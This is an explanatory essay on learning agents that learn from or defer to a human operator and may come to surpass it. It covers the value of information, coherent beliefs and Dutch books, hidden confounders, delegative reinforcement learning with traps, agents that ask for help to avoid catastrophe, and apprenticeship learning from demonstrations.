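average over observations of (value of the best action given that observation) ≥ value of the best single action chosen without looking.

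A person who acts without looking has to choose one action for every possible observation. Looking first lets them choose a different action for each observation, or the same one every time. The gain from looking is zero only if a single action would be best whatever they saw.

Suppose someone could produce one source of information, B, from another, A, by discarding or scrambling parts of A without knowing the truth. David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that A is then at least as valuable as B in every decision problem, because anyone with A could do the scrambling themselves and act as they would have with B. He also proved the converse, that if B can't be produced this way, it is worth more than A in some decision problem. A forgetful person's memory is the full record with parts discarded or scrambled, so the full record is worth at least as much.

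For a simple example, suppose that one of two roads is open, each with equal probability, and three passers-by each say which. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. An operator who remembers only the last answer is right 70% of the time. An agent that remembers all three follows the majority and is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Two answers are no better than one, since the second can only agree with the first or create a tie. Five answers raise the score to 0.837. If all the passers-by are repeating the same rumour, the score stays at 0.70 no matter how many answers the agent remembers.

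A faithful copy of this operator scores 0.70 even if it remembers all three answers. It learns that only the last answer affects what the operator does, so it ignores the others. A copy that always takes the operator's most likely action also ignores them. Perfect recall therefore helps an agent that chooses the best action, but not one that reproduces this operator's choices.

Filtering can help if the operator forgets at random. Suppose the operator remembers only one of the three answers, with each equally likely to be remembered. When two passers-by say "left" and one says "right", the operator goes left two thirds of the time, so a copy that always takes the operator's most likely action goes left every time. This copy therefore follows the majority and scores 0.784, while the operator and a faithful copy still score 0.70.

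Forgetting can also change how an operator approaches a task. Zhu, Katt and Kaski, in *More Than Irrational* (2026), simulate an agent that starts in a hallway. It can look at an object in a room at one end, and must then walk to the matching object at the other end. It earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed time it used if it gets there, and nothing if it goes to the wrong object or runs out of time. At every step, it loses each memory of the object with a fixed probability. The researchers trained agents to act as well as possible at several levels of forgetting.

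With perfect memory, the agent looked at the object once and walked straight to the match. With a 40% chance of forgetting, it observed the object more times before leaving. At 70%, it went back to look again after apparently forgetting. With no memory, it guessed without looking.

Going back makes sense for the forgetful agent but wastes steps for one that remembers. With a limit of 100 steps, a successful run earns 0.82 if it takes 20 steps and 0.64 if it takes 40. An agent with perfect memory that faithfully copied the forgetful one would make the extra trips just as often and lose the same reward.

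Zhu and colleagues then estimated an agent's rate of forgetting by watching its actions, and got accurate results within 100 steps. This could help a machine identify which of an operator's habits only compensate for a poor memory. However, they gave their method the rules of the maze, the general form of the forgetting and the best policy for each level of forgetting in advance. All the agents were programs, so the results don't show how much reward people lose by forgetting.

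### Beliefs that fit together

Good's theorem is about the value an agent *expects* from extra evidence, according to its own probabilities. Whether the evidence actually helps depends on how accurate those probabilities are. *Coherent beliefs* obey the axioms of probability and change by Bayes' rule, but they can still be inaccurate.

Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have an illness, and a test flags 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Out of 1,000 patients, the test flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 180 of the 900 who are healthy. An operator who treats everyone the test flags treats 180 healthy patients and misses 10 ill ones, an error rate of 19%.

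Only a third of the flagged patients are ill. A coherent agent that knows the 10% rate of illness, and counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, treats a patient only if illness is more likely than not. It therefore treats nobody and misses the 100 patients who are ill, an error rate of 10%. If missing an illness is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the operator's rule is better. A rule can therefore seem poorly reasoned to an observer who ignores how bad each mistake is, yet be sensible.

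Suppose, though, that the doctor really does become 90% confident that a flagged patient is ill, confusing this with the test's 90% success rate on ill patients. The *Dutch book argument*, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, is one way to say what is wrong with incoherent beliefs. It has three premises:

- Someone who believes a claim with probability p thinks p is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and will buy or sell at that price.
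- Deals that are fair separately are also fair together.
- It is irrational to accept a set of deals that is certain to lose money.

Someone who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance will pay 1.20 for two tickets, one that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it doesn't, and so will lose 0.20 either way. A bookmaker can find a set of bets that guarantees a person a loss if, and only if, that person's beliefs break the axioms of probability.

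David Lewis devised a version for updating beliefs, which applies to the doctor. Suppose that before the test the doctor accepts the correct figures, including that a third of flagged patients are ill, but plans to become 90% confident that the patient is ill after a positive result. The doctor sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays 1 if the patient is ill. The price is 1/3, and the sale is cancelled if the test is negative. If the test is positive, the doctor buys an identical ticket from the bookmaker for 0.90. The payouts then cancel, and the doctor loses 0.567.

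So far, the doctor loses 0.567 if the test is positive and nothing if it is negative. To guarantee a loss either way, the bookmaker also sells the doctor, before the test, a ticket that pays 0.567 if the test is positive. The test flags 27% of patients, so a fair price is 0.27 × 0.567 = 0.153. The doctor then loses 0.153 whatever the result, because the ticket's payout only cancels the 0.567 loss if the test is positive, and the ticket is worthless if the test is negative.

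The *accuracy argument* compares beliefs with the truth instead of with betting prices. The error is usually the sum of the squared differences between each belief and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Beliefs of 60% in rain and 60% in no rain have an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Beliefs of 50% in each have an error of 0.50 either way.

De Finetti proved that, under this measure, every incoherent set of beliefs has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever turns out to be true, and that no coherent set has such an alternative. James Joyce (1998) turned this into an argument for coherence and extended it to other measures of error. The argument assumes that the aim of belief is accuracy, that the measure of error is suitable, and that it is irrational to hold beliefs when an alternative is certain to be more accurate.

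Neither argument shows that a coherent agent will earn more reward than an incoherent operator. People with incoherent beliefs lose money to a bookmaker only if they bet with one. The accuracy argument shows that some coherent set of beliefs would be more accurate than theirs, but not that every coherent set would be. Beliefs of 90% in rain and 10% in no rain are coherent, but if it stays dry, their error is 1.62, about three times that of the person who gave 60% to both.

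The same thing can happen to the doctor's coherent replacement. The table shows results for three agents that apply Bayes' rule correctly and count both mistakes as equally bad.

| Starting belief that a patient is ill | Belief after a positive test | Belief after a negative test | Patients treated | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 33% | 1% | Nobody | 10% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | Everyone flagged | 19% |
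| 90% | 98% | 53% | Everyone | 90% |

A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from any of these agents. The agent that starts at 50% makes exactly the same mistakes as the operator, and the one that starts at 90% does far worse.

Free evidence can even increase the number of mistakes. Without the test, an agent that starts out 30% confident that each patient is ill treats nobody and errs in 10% of cases. With the test, it becomes 66% confident that flagged patients are ill, treats them, and errs in 19% of cases. The agent expected the test to reduce its error rate, as Good's theorem requires, from 30% to 17%.

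Experience can correct a bad starting belief, provided the agent later finds out who was ill. If the agent starts by considering every rate of illness equally likely, it estimates the rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k ill patients out of n. If one of the first ten patients is ill, it estimates 17%. It is then only 47% confident that a flagged patient is ill, so it stops treating flagged patients.

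Coherence doesn't require an agent to learn in this way. A coherent agent may believe that each patient has a 50% chance of being ill, independent of the others. It can remember a million patients perfectly and still give the next one a 50% chance. The matching guarantee doesn't cover this agent because the guarantee requires prior support, and the agent gives the true rate a probability of zero.

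### When the operator sees more

Like the matching guarantee, the argument for surpassing the operator assumes that the agent sees everything the operator sees. If it doesn't, the operator can have the advantage under Blackwell's theorem. Suppose the operator on the road has a private tip that is right 80% of the time. An agent without the tip that remembers all three passers-by and combines their answers perfectly is still right only 78.4% of the time.

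An operator's education is not private information in this sense. If it is complete before the task begins, it is part of the operator's fixed policy, which the matching guarantee allows for. But it weakens the conjecture about superhuman performance, because the operator arrives with decades of observations while the agent starts with only a prior. Cohen and colleagues' cancer research example therefore depends on someone giving the agent enough relevant data.

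Private information that varies from case to case causes more trouble. In *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), Ghoummaid and Shalit study how to learn from records of human decisions when the data omit a *hidden confounder*, a factor that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They note that in medicine the human expert can typically see this factor.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients are frail and the rest are robust. The doctor can see at the bedside which patients are frail but doesn't record it. Robust patients recover 90% of the time with a treatment and 60% without it. Frail patients recover 10% of the time with it and 50% without it. The doctor treats only the robust patients, so 70% of all patients recover.

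A faithful copy can't see who is frail, so it treats a random half of the patients, much as the stock trader's copy buys and sells at random. The recovery rate would be 50% if everyone were treated and 55% if no one were, so the copy's rate is 52.5%.

An agent that seeks the highest recovery rate can do even worse. In the records, 90% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones do. If the agent attributes this difference to the treatment, it treats everyone and expects 90% to recover, but only 50% do. Remembering more of these records only makes it more confident in the wrong figure. It can correct the figure by treating patients itself and watching the results, but without seeing frailty it cannot achieve a recovery rate above 55%. The doctor stays 15 percentage points ahead, so the matching guarantee fails.

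According to Ghoummaid and Shalit, learning is impossible in this setting without some assumption about the hidden confounder. They assume that knowing the confounder would change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ. If a doctor treats 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones, the odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, compared with 1 to 1 overall, so Λ is 4. No finite Λ is large enough for the doctor who always treats robust patients and never treats frail ones.

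Given Λ, their method estimates a range for the results of each action. Suppose between 55% and 85% of a certain type of patient would recover with treatment, and between 50% and 65% without it. The method compares actions by the most each could lose relative to the alternative. Treating could lose at most 65 − 55 = 10 percentage points, and not treating could lose at most 85 − 50 = 35. The method can also defer to the doctor, and the possible loss from deferring depends on how the doctor's own decisions turned out. It therefore learns to leave the doctor the kinds of patient the doctor handles well.

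Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that, under certain assumptions about the estimated ranges, the combined system outperforms both the doctor and the model alone, and it also did so in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data. But no one can determine the right value of Λ from the records, because they don't contain the confounder. They say that how to choose it is still being researched.

The agent can also use the operator's choice as evidence. Ghoummaid and Shalit point to work by Stensrud and colleagues (2024) on when this beats any policy based only on what the agent can see. In the road example, the agent should follow the operator, whose private tip is right 80% of the time, unless all three passers-by say otherwise. If the tip is independent of their answers, the agent is right with probability

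0.343 + 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.847.

The first term covers the cases where all three passers-by are right, and the second covers the cases where they disagree with one another and the agent follows the operator. The agent now scores higher than the operator and higher than it did before, but only while the operator keeps making choices it can observe. Cohen and colleagues' agent, by contrast, stops asking once it expects to learn little from the answers.

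### How soon would the advantage appear?

Before publishing the theorems, Cohen presented an early version of the agent in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). The agent needs a good model of physics, and Christiano asked in the comments why anyone who had one wouldn't just simulate a person and give them a long time to think. Cohen replied with the same conjecture about superhuman performance, but admitted he hadn't proved it.

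Cohen argued that the agent should far surpass people well before it can simulate anyone perfectly, because people reach human-level performance with very rough models of one another. He also wrote that the agent would eventually "outperform" whatever policy the operator follows, but his theorem guarantees only that it will do no worse in the limit.

Christiano objected that this ignores the computation required for the agent's exhaustive search. With two actions per step and 50 steps per episode, the search covers 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵. He bet that the result would not be smarter than a group of 10¹⁵ people, who could match the agent by dividing up the same search but would probably do something cleverer.

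Cohen answered that a practical version would use a method such as Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences instead of checking them all. Christiano's objection doesn't refute the conjecture that people waste much of their evidence, but it does mean that an agent could use the evidence far better than one person and still be a poor use of the computation.

Coherent beliefs also require a lot of computation. An agent that is unsure about 100 yes-or-no facts, and can't assume that they are independent, needs a probability for each of about 10³⁰ combinations. Perfect recall sometimes reduces the work. Zhu and colleagues explain that if an agent forgets nothing and knows the rules of its world, it can update its latest beliefs with each new observation, without going back over its history. If its memories change, it has to reconsider the whole history.

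Working out what a forgetful person believes is harder still. In the paper's model, the computation needed for an exact answer grows at least as fast as the factorial of the number of steps, which is already above 2 × 10¹⁸ for 20 steps. The paper's approximation makes the computation proportional to the number of steps.

Christiano also found that a prior in the early version made the agent's behaviour "incredibly weird" at any finite time. The prior was meant to favour fast world-models as part of the safety argument, but it didn't count the time needed to construct a model. A slow model could therefore compute its predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance, store them in a table, and be counted as fast.

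He estimated that the penalty for slowness would have no effect until after BB(10¹²) episodes, where BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Cohen accepted the point and replaced the prior. The theorem had depended on a penalty that would never matter in practice, though this flaw didn't make the agent less capable.

In the same thread, Cohen suggested a way that the theorems might apply much sooner, though he called his own confidence in it "shady". The agent would consider only world-models that need at most k steps of computation for each prediction, and the most accurate of these could take the place of the true world-model. He expected the agent to be intelligent enough for practical purposes once k exceeds what a human brain can do.

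But the agent's observations still come from the real world, not from the best model it has the compute to run. If the true world-model is too slow to be on the list, prior support fails and the guarantee no longer holds. An agent with as much computing power as a brain also may not use it as well as a brain does.

Forgetting can be the right choice for an agent with limited computation, because Good's theorem applies only when evidence takes no resources to use. In the road example, suppose that storing and comparing each extra answer uses up 0.05 of the reward for choosing the right road. An agent that uses all three answers then gets 0.784 − 0.10 = 0.684 on average, less than the 0.70 of the operator who remembers only the last.

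## What happens to the guarantee when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Some mistakes allow no recovery. Suppose a machine has two buttons. Pressing one gives a reward of 1 at every later step and pressing the other gives 0, whatever anyone presses afterwards. The agent can't tell which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

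Suppose an agent must choose between two buttons, and the wrong one sends it to hell, with no way back. No learner can solve this problem without help. The left button is good in one possible world, and the right button is good in another. Before the first press, the agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it presses left with the same probability, p. It ends up in hell with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one world the agent loses everything with probability at least 1/2. A prior favouring the left button only changes which world that is. More intelligence doesn't help either, because there is no evidence yet to reason from.

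Hell is an example of what *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a *trap*, a state that, once reached, makes the total loss grow at least in proportion to the number of steps. By this definition, a mistake that loses a hundredth of a point at every step forever leads to a trap, but one that loses 1,000 points once does not. Most theorems about learning from rewards rule out traps by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was, or that the task regularly restarts.

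An operator gives the agent another way to avoid mistakes that cannot be undone. If the agent sees a trustworthy operator press the left button, it can press left too, without ever trying the right button.

### Two ways to compare an agent with its operator

Suppose the operator would press the good button, but the agent presses the bad one. One way to judge the agent is to compare it with what the operator would earn by taking over now, from the agent's current situation. The operator would also earn 0, so the agent matches the operator perfectly from the second step onwards. The other way is to run each of them separately from the same starting point. The operator then earns 1 per step while the agent earns 0, so after a thousand steps the agent is about a thousand points behind.

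Asymptotic optimality and the matching guarantee for the boxed agent both use the first, forgiving comparison. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the reward guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does too. That paper's main theorem uses separate lives, as does Kosoy's. Foster and colleagues' bound for copies also compares whole runs from the start, but it assumes that the damage from each run is repaired before the next begins.

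### Why an agent should not try everything

An asymptotically optimal agent must approach the best possible policy in every world whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose all access to anything that could destroy it, with probability 1.

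The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a certain roof four times without benefit. In some possible world that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, the fifth jump brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped at four jumps would miss that reward, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal in that world. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it has to jump a fifth time in the real one too. The same applies to every later jump. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

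This assumes that the real world never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that already had that would have no reason to look elsewhere. The agent also survives if it loses every opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital that doesn't allow pens. (A chess program can't destroy itself either, but nobody would call it incapacitated.)

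One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out forever.

An agent that weighs the risks can also decide not to take them. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the first step is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so the agent experiments. But if it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so it never tries again. If the date is step 200, the agent gets half the reward available from then on.

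### Leaving exploration to the operator

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to the operator. It decides when to defer in much the same way as the boxed agent, but it plans over an unending discounted future instead of one episode, using a weighted average of all its world-models. Like the boxed agent, it stops deferring and matches its operator in the limit.

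Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its operator, and its own plans may not be safe. Suppose the coin game has a third action, a red button that breaks the machine, so that every later reward is 0. The operator never presses it. If Mentee wrongly expects a high reward from the button, it may press it. The matching theorem still holds, because the operator could do no better with a broken machine. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and claim only that the exploration is safe.

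They also tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The operator knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the operator on about 7% of steps and earned more on average than the operator did. It also out-earned three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

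Mentee surpassed its operator here because the operator wandered past the dispensers without staying, while Mentee could learn where they were and return. The test favoured Mentee in that prior support held exactly, because Mentee's list of possible operators contained every policy that picks evenly among some set of directions in each cell.

### When the operator is safe but mediocre

Kosoy proves a stronger result by assuming more about the operator. In every state, the operator must

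- never take an action that reduces the best long-run reward still available, which rules out entering traps, and
- take an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

Kosoy calls such an operator "ε-sane". The coin-flipping operator who never presses the red button qualifies for any ε below 1/2. An operator who plays heads 1% of the time and tails otherwise qualifies if ε is below 0.01, despite averaging only 0.505 per step.

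The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally likely. Each one describes both how the world responds to actions and how the operator behaves, and the operator it describes must be ε-sane. There are finitely many states and actions, the agent always knows which state it is in, and it knows the reward for each state. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
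2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis says the operator would never take that action in this state. If so, it defers. Otherwise, it acts.
3. After each step, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cutoff.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and it defers when no action passes.

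Suppose the agent knows that one of the three actions in the coin game pays 1, one pays 1/2 and one breaks the machine, but not which is which. It also knows that the operator flips a fair coin to choose between the two safe actions. Each action breaks the machine under two of the six possible hypotheses, so the agent defers to the operator. If the operator plays tails and earns 1/2, two hypotheses remain: either heads pays 1 and the red button breaks the machine, or the red button pays 1 and heads breaks it. The best action under each hypothesis breaks the machine under the other, so the agent defers again. Once the operator plays heads, which takes two deferrals on average, the agent knows that heads is both safe and best. From then on it earns 1 per step, compared with the operator's average of 0.75, without ever having pressed the red button.

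The agent stays out of traps as long as the true hypothesis remains on its list, because every action that passes the check is then one the operator might take. The chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most the cutoff times one less than the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and a cutoff of 0.001, that is 0.9%. Lowering the cutoff reduces this risk but leads to more deferrals, because even a very unlikely hypothesis can then block an action. The agent can't keep deferring forever, because the hypotheses differ on what the operator might do, so each deferral gives it information.

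Kosoy's theorem bounds the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy, over its whole life from the starting state. With value on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is less than

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, and γ is the discount factor. The quantity t measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost, in steps' worth of reward, and C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The bound holds once γ is close enough to 1.

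This guarantees that the agent surpasses any operator who falls short of the best policy by a fixed amount, once the bound is below that amount. For the coin-flipping operator, the amount is 0.25. The agent couldn't do this by always deferring. Kosoy points out that in a world without traps, even an operator who acts at random can be ε-sane, and an agent that always deferred to that operator would keep losing reward.

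The boxed agent could also surpass an operator who sometimes made good moves, but it had trouble learning long plans because such an operator rarely carries one out in full. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can learn about each state separately and combine what it learns. Making the operator ten times less likely to take the best action raises the bound by a factor of at most 1.8.

### The price of the bound

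An agent with discount factor γ plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Because of the fourth root, making the bound ten times smaller requires a horizon 10,000 times longer. The bound on the number of deferrals then rises only about tenfold, so the bound on their share of the horizon falls by a factor of about 1,000. The designer has to choose the horizon in advance because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

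With ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 1, and assuming C = 1, the bound reaches 0.1 at a horizon of about 600 billion steps. An actual agent may learn much faster, as the three-action game shows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The number of hypotheses matters most. Even with ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign a next state to each state-action pair. If the list included all of them, the factor N^(6/4) would be 10³⁰, and the horizon would have to be 10¹²⁰ times longer to offset it.

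The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, although *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes the bound as growing in proportion to it. Kosoy makes the same point in a reply included in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a blog post explaining her work. She also clarifies that the agent can take an action it hasn't seen the operator take, as long as it is fairly confident that the operator could take that action in that state.

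The post points out another assumption, that the human and the agent choose from the same set of actions. This is reasonable if both press keys on a computer. But a robot's arm can't move exactly as a human arm does, so watching a person carry a pan of hot oil safely doesn't prove that the robot can do it.

The requirement that the operator never enters a trap is also demanding. An operator who accidentally presses the red button once in a million steps would almost certainly break the machine long before a horizon of 600 billion steps. The check doesn't protect the agent from this, because it depends on whether the operator might take an action, not how often.

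### Learning in states that never repeat

A self-driving car never sees the same street scene twice, so it can't learn what to do in each state separately. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between states instead, and studies an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them and learns only by asking the operator what to do.

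The goal is for the agent's total extra risk, compared with the operator's, to approach zero as the number of steps grows. A small average risk isn't enough, because it accumulates. An extra risk of 0.01% per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

Their central assumption, *local generalisation*, is that if the operator took some action in an earlier state, taking it in the current state is at most L × (distance between the two states) worse than what the operator would do now. L is a constant, and each state is a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each feature that matters.

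Suppose the agent has seen a doctor decide not to operate on a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a similar spot of 3.1 mm. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, making the same decision adds at most 0.002 to the risk. If the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, size in millimetres is a bad measure of similarity, and the assumption may fail.

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, when the operator's policy could be anything, an agent whose rate of questions shrinks to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the operator would always avoid. They therefore also assume that the operator follows a deterministic policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, "simple enough" means that a learner told the right answer after every guess makes at most *d* mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the states.

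Some simple rules don't meet this condition. If the operator brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than a certain distance, an adversary can keep choosing distances between the shortest known to be safe and the longest known to be unsafe. The theorem covers such rules only if the states come from probability distributions that aren't too concentrated.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

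The same three researchers and Juan Liévano-Karim extended this result to reward in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They built the algorithm and its guarantee in three stages, which they call reductions.

The method takes a learner that normally hears the operator's answer after every guess and lets it ask on only about *k* of the *T* steps, chosen at random. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by *T/k*. If it asks on a tenth of the steps, it makes at most 10*d* mistakes on average instead of *d*.

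The agent also checks for unfamiliar situations. Before taking the action that the learner proposes, it looks for an earlier state, within a distance δ of the current one, in which it asked and the operator took that action. If there is none, it asks the operator and copies the operator's action. A wrong action can therefore pass the check only if it is at most Lδ worse than the operator's. The check can trigger only a limited number of questions, because only about (1/δ)ⁿ points can fit into a space of fixed size if they are all more than δ apart.

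The last stage uses the same algorithm and splits the agent's loss of reward into the loss from choosing worse actions than the operator would in the same states, and the loss from ending up in worse states. The local generalisation assumption now also applies to how the world moves from state to state, so a wrong action that passes the check changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. These small changes add up, and each can affect the rewards at all later steps, so the loss of reward is at most about T times the bound on total extra risk.

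To balance the number of questions against the size of the loss, the researchers set δ = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent then makes T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and each adds at most T^(−2/(2n+2)) to the risk. The total extra risk is T^(−1/(2n+2)), which approaches zero. Multiplying by T gives the bound on lost reward,

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions grows at the same rate as the total loss. Both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with questions both approach zero. As far as the researchers know, this is the first such guarantee for an agent that has infinitely many possible states, gets no resets and can make mistakes it can't undo.

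The average loss per step falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is very slow when there are many features. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million (2²²) times as many with ten. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question at random falls equally slowly. With ten features, it is 53% in a run of a million steps and 28% in a run of a trillion, not counting questions about unfamiliar states.

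The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent also has to measure distances between states perfectly. That amounts to always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar, which they describe as a major open problem.

### What each assumption makes possible

| | Mentee, by Cohen and colleagues | Agent by Kosoy | Agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* |
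|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Operator | Best possible policy | Operator |
| Starting point of the comparison | Agent's current history | Same starting state, separate lives | Same starting state, separate lives |
| Operator | Any policy the prior includes | Avoids traps and takes an optimal action with probability above ε | Deterministic policy from a learnable class |
| World | Any computable world | Finite states and a finite list of hypotheses | Infinite states with local generalisation |

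Kosoy's agent can surpass its operator because the operator sometimes takes the best action and the agent knows how much reward each state brings. The operator shows which actions are safe, and the agent works out which of them is best. The agent that uses local generalisation can handle infinitely many states, but it only tries to predict what the operator would do and doesn't consider reward when choosing actions.

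In the coin game with the red button, an operator who always plays tails doesn't satisfy Kosoy's condition, because tails is never the best action. The agent that relies on local generalisation can learn from this operator, but it learns to play tails. If the operator's policy is to press the red button whenever the machine makes a certain noise, the agent learns to do the same. The theorem for this agent doesn't assume that the operator is safe, and it guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as its operator.

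Infinite state spaces only partly explain why the second bound falls so slowly. With one feature, its average loss falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of steps, the same rate at which Kosoy's bound falls with the horizon. With more features, it falls more slowly than Kosoy's. Reducing the average loss tenfold takes a million times as many steps with two features, and 10²² times as many with ten.

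Neither paper shows how to surpass an operator in states that never repeat. An agent that did so would have to judge from similar states both which actions are safe and which of the safe actions is better. It would also need an operator who sometimes takes the better action.

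## Can the agent surpass the operator when it is never told the reward?

Kosoy's agent was given the reward for each state, but for many tasks nobody can supply those numbers. A delivery driver may be unable to say how many minutes a litre of fuel is worth, but their driving reflects some trade-off between the two. An agent that only watches has to infer what the driver is trying to achieve before it can do better. Researchers call this inference *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it works out rewards from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. When an agent uses this inference to learn a task from someone who already performs it, they call it *apprenticeship learning*.

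### Matching without knowing the aim

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the operator's reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of a situation. The agent knows the features but not the weights.

Suppose a driver cares about two features of a trip, time and fuel, each scored from 0 to 10, where lower is better. There are three routes.

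| Route | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Town (the operator's choice) | 6 | 5 |
| Motorway | 2 | 7 |
| Back road | 8 | 1 |

If time has weight w and fuel has weight 1 − w, the operator's cost per trip is 6w + 5(1 − w). An agent whose trips also average 6 for time and 5 for fuel has the same cost, whatever w is. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore looks for a policy whose average features are close to the operator's. They prove that it finishes in a small number of rounds and performs nearly as well as the operator, even though it may never recover the true weights.

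The guarantee covers only rewards built from the listed features. If the driver also takes care not to break parcels, and nobody listed breakages, the agent can match the driver's time and fuel use but break more parcels.

Matching the operator's average features guarantees the agent the operator's average reward even when weights are negative, as on a sightseeing tour where a longer trip is better. No guarantee of surpassing the operator can be this general. Suppose the agent can't rule out either a reward R or its opposite, −R. Any policy that earns more than the operator under R earns less than the operator under −R. To guarantee that it will surpass the operator, the agent needs some reason to rule out the reversed reward.

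### Knowing which direction is better

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, showed that an agent can substantially outperform its operator. The agent also needs to know the sign of each weight. In the example, it knows that using more time or fuel is worse, but not how much each matters.

They treat the problem as a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make the agent look worst compared with the operator. If the agent always takes the motorway, it uses 4 fewer units of time than the operator but 2 more units of fuel, so the opponent puts all the weight on fuel and the agent is 2 behind. If it always takes the back road, the opponent puts all the weight on time, and the agent is again 2 behind. But if it takes each route on half its trips, it averages 5 units of time and 4 of fuel, which is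 1 less than the operator on each. It is then 1 ahead whatever weights the opponent picks.

With more features, the solution is harder to find by hand. In each round, the algorithm raises the weights of the features on which the agent does worse than the operator, then finds a good policy for the new weights. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

The agent beats this operator because the town route is a poor choice whatever positive weights the two costs have. If the operator always took the motorway, no mixture of routes would be better on both costs, and the agent could only match the operator. The guarantee is also conservative. If time has a weight of 0.7, the mixture costs 4.7 compared with the operator's 5.7, but the motorway alone would cost 3.5.

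### Beating every demonstration at once

The mixture is better than the town route on average, but every individual trip is worse on one of the costs. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) look for a single behaviour that is at least as good as each demonstration on every cost, which economists call *Pareto dominance*. With any non-negative weights, the total cost of such a behaviour can't be higher than the demonstration's. This holds even if the weights change between demonstrations, for instance because the driver was in a hurry on Monday and saving fuel on Tuesday.

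Often no behaviour dominates all the demonstrations, so they minimize how far the agent is from doing so by a margin. For each demonstration and each cost, this *subdominance* is

max(0, α × (agent's cost − demonstrated cost) + β),

where β sets the margin and α sets how much each unit of cost counts. One version of the method adds up the results for all the costs.

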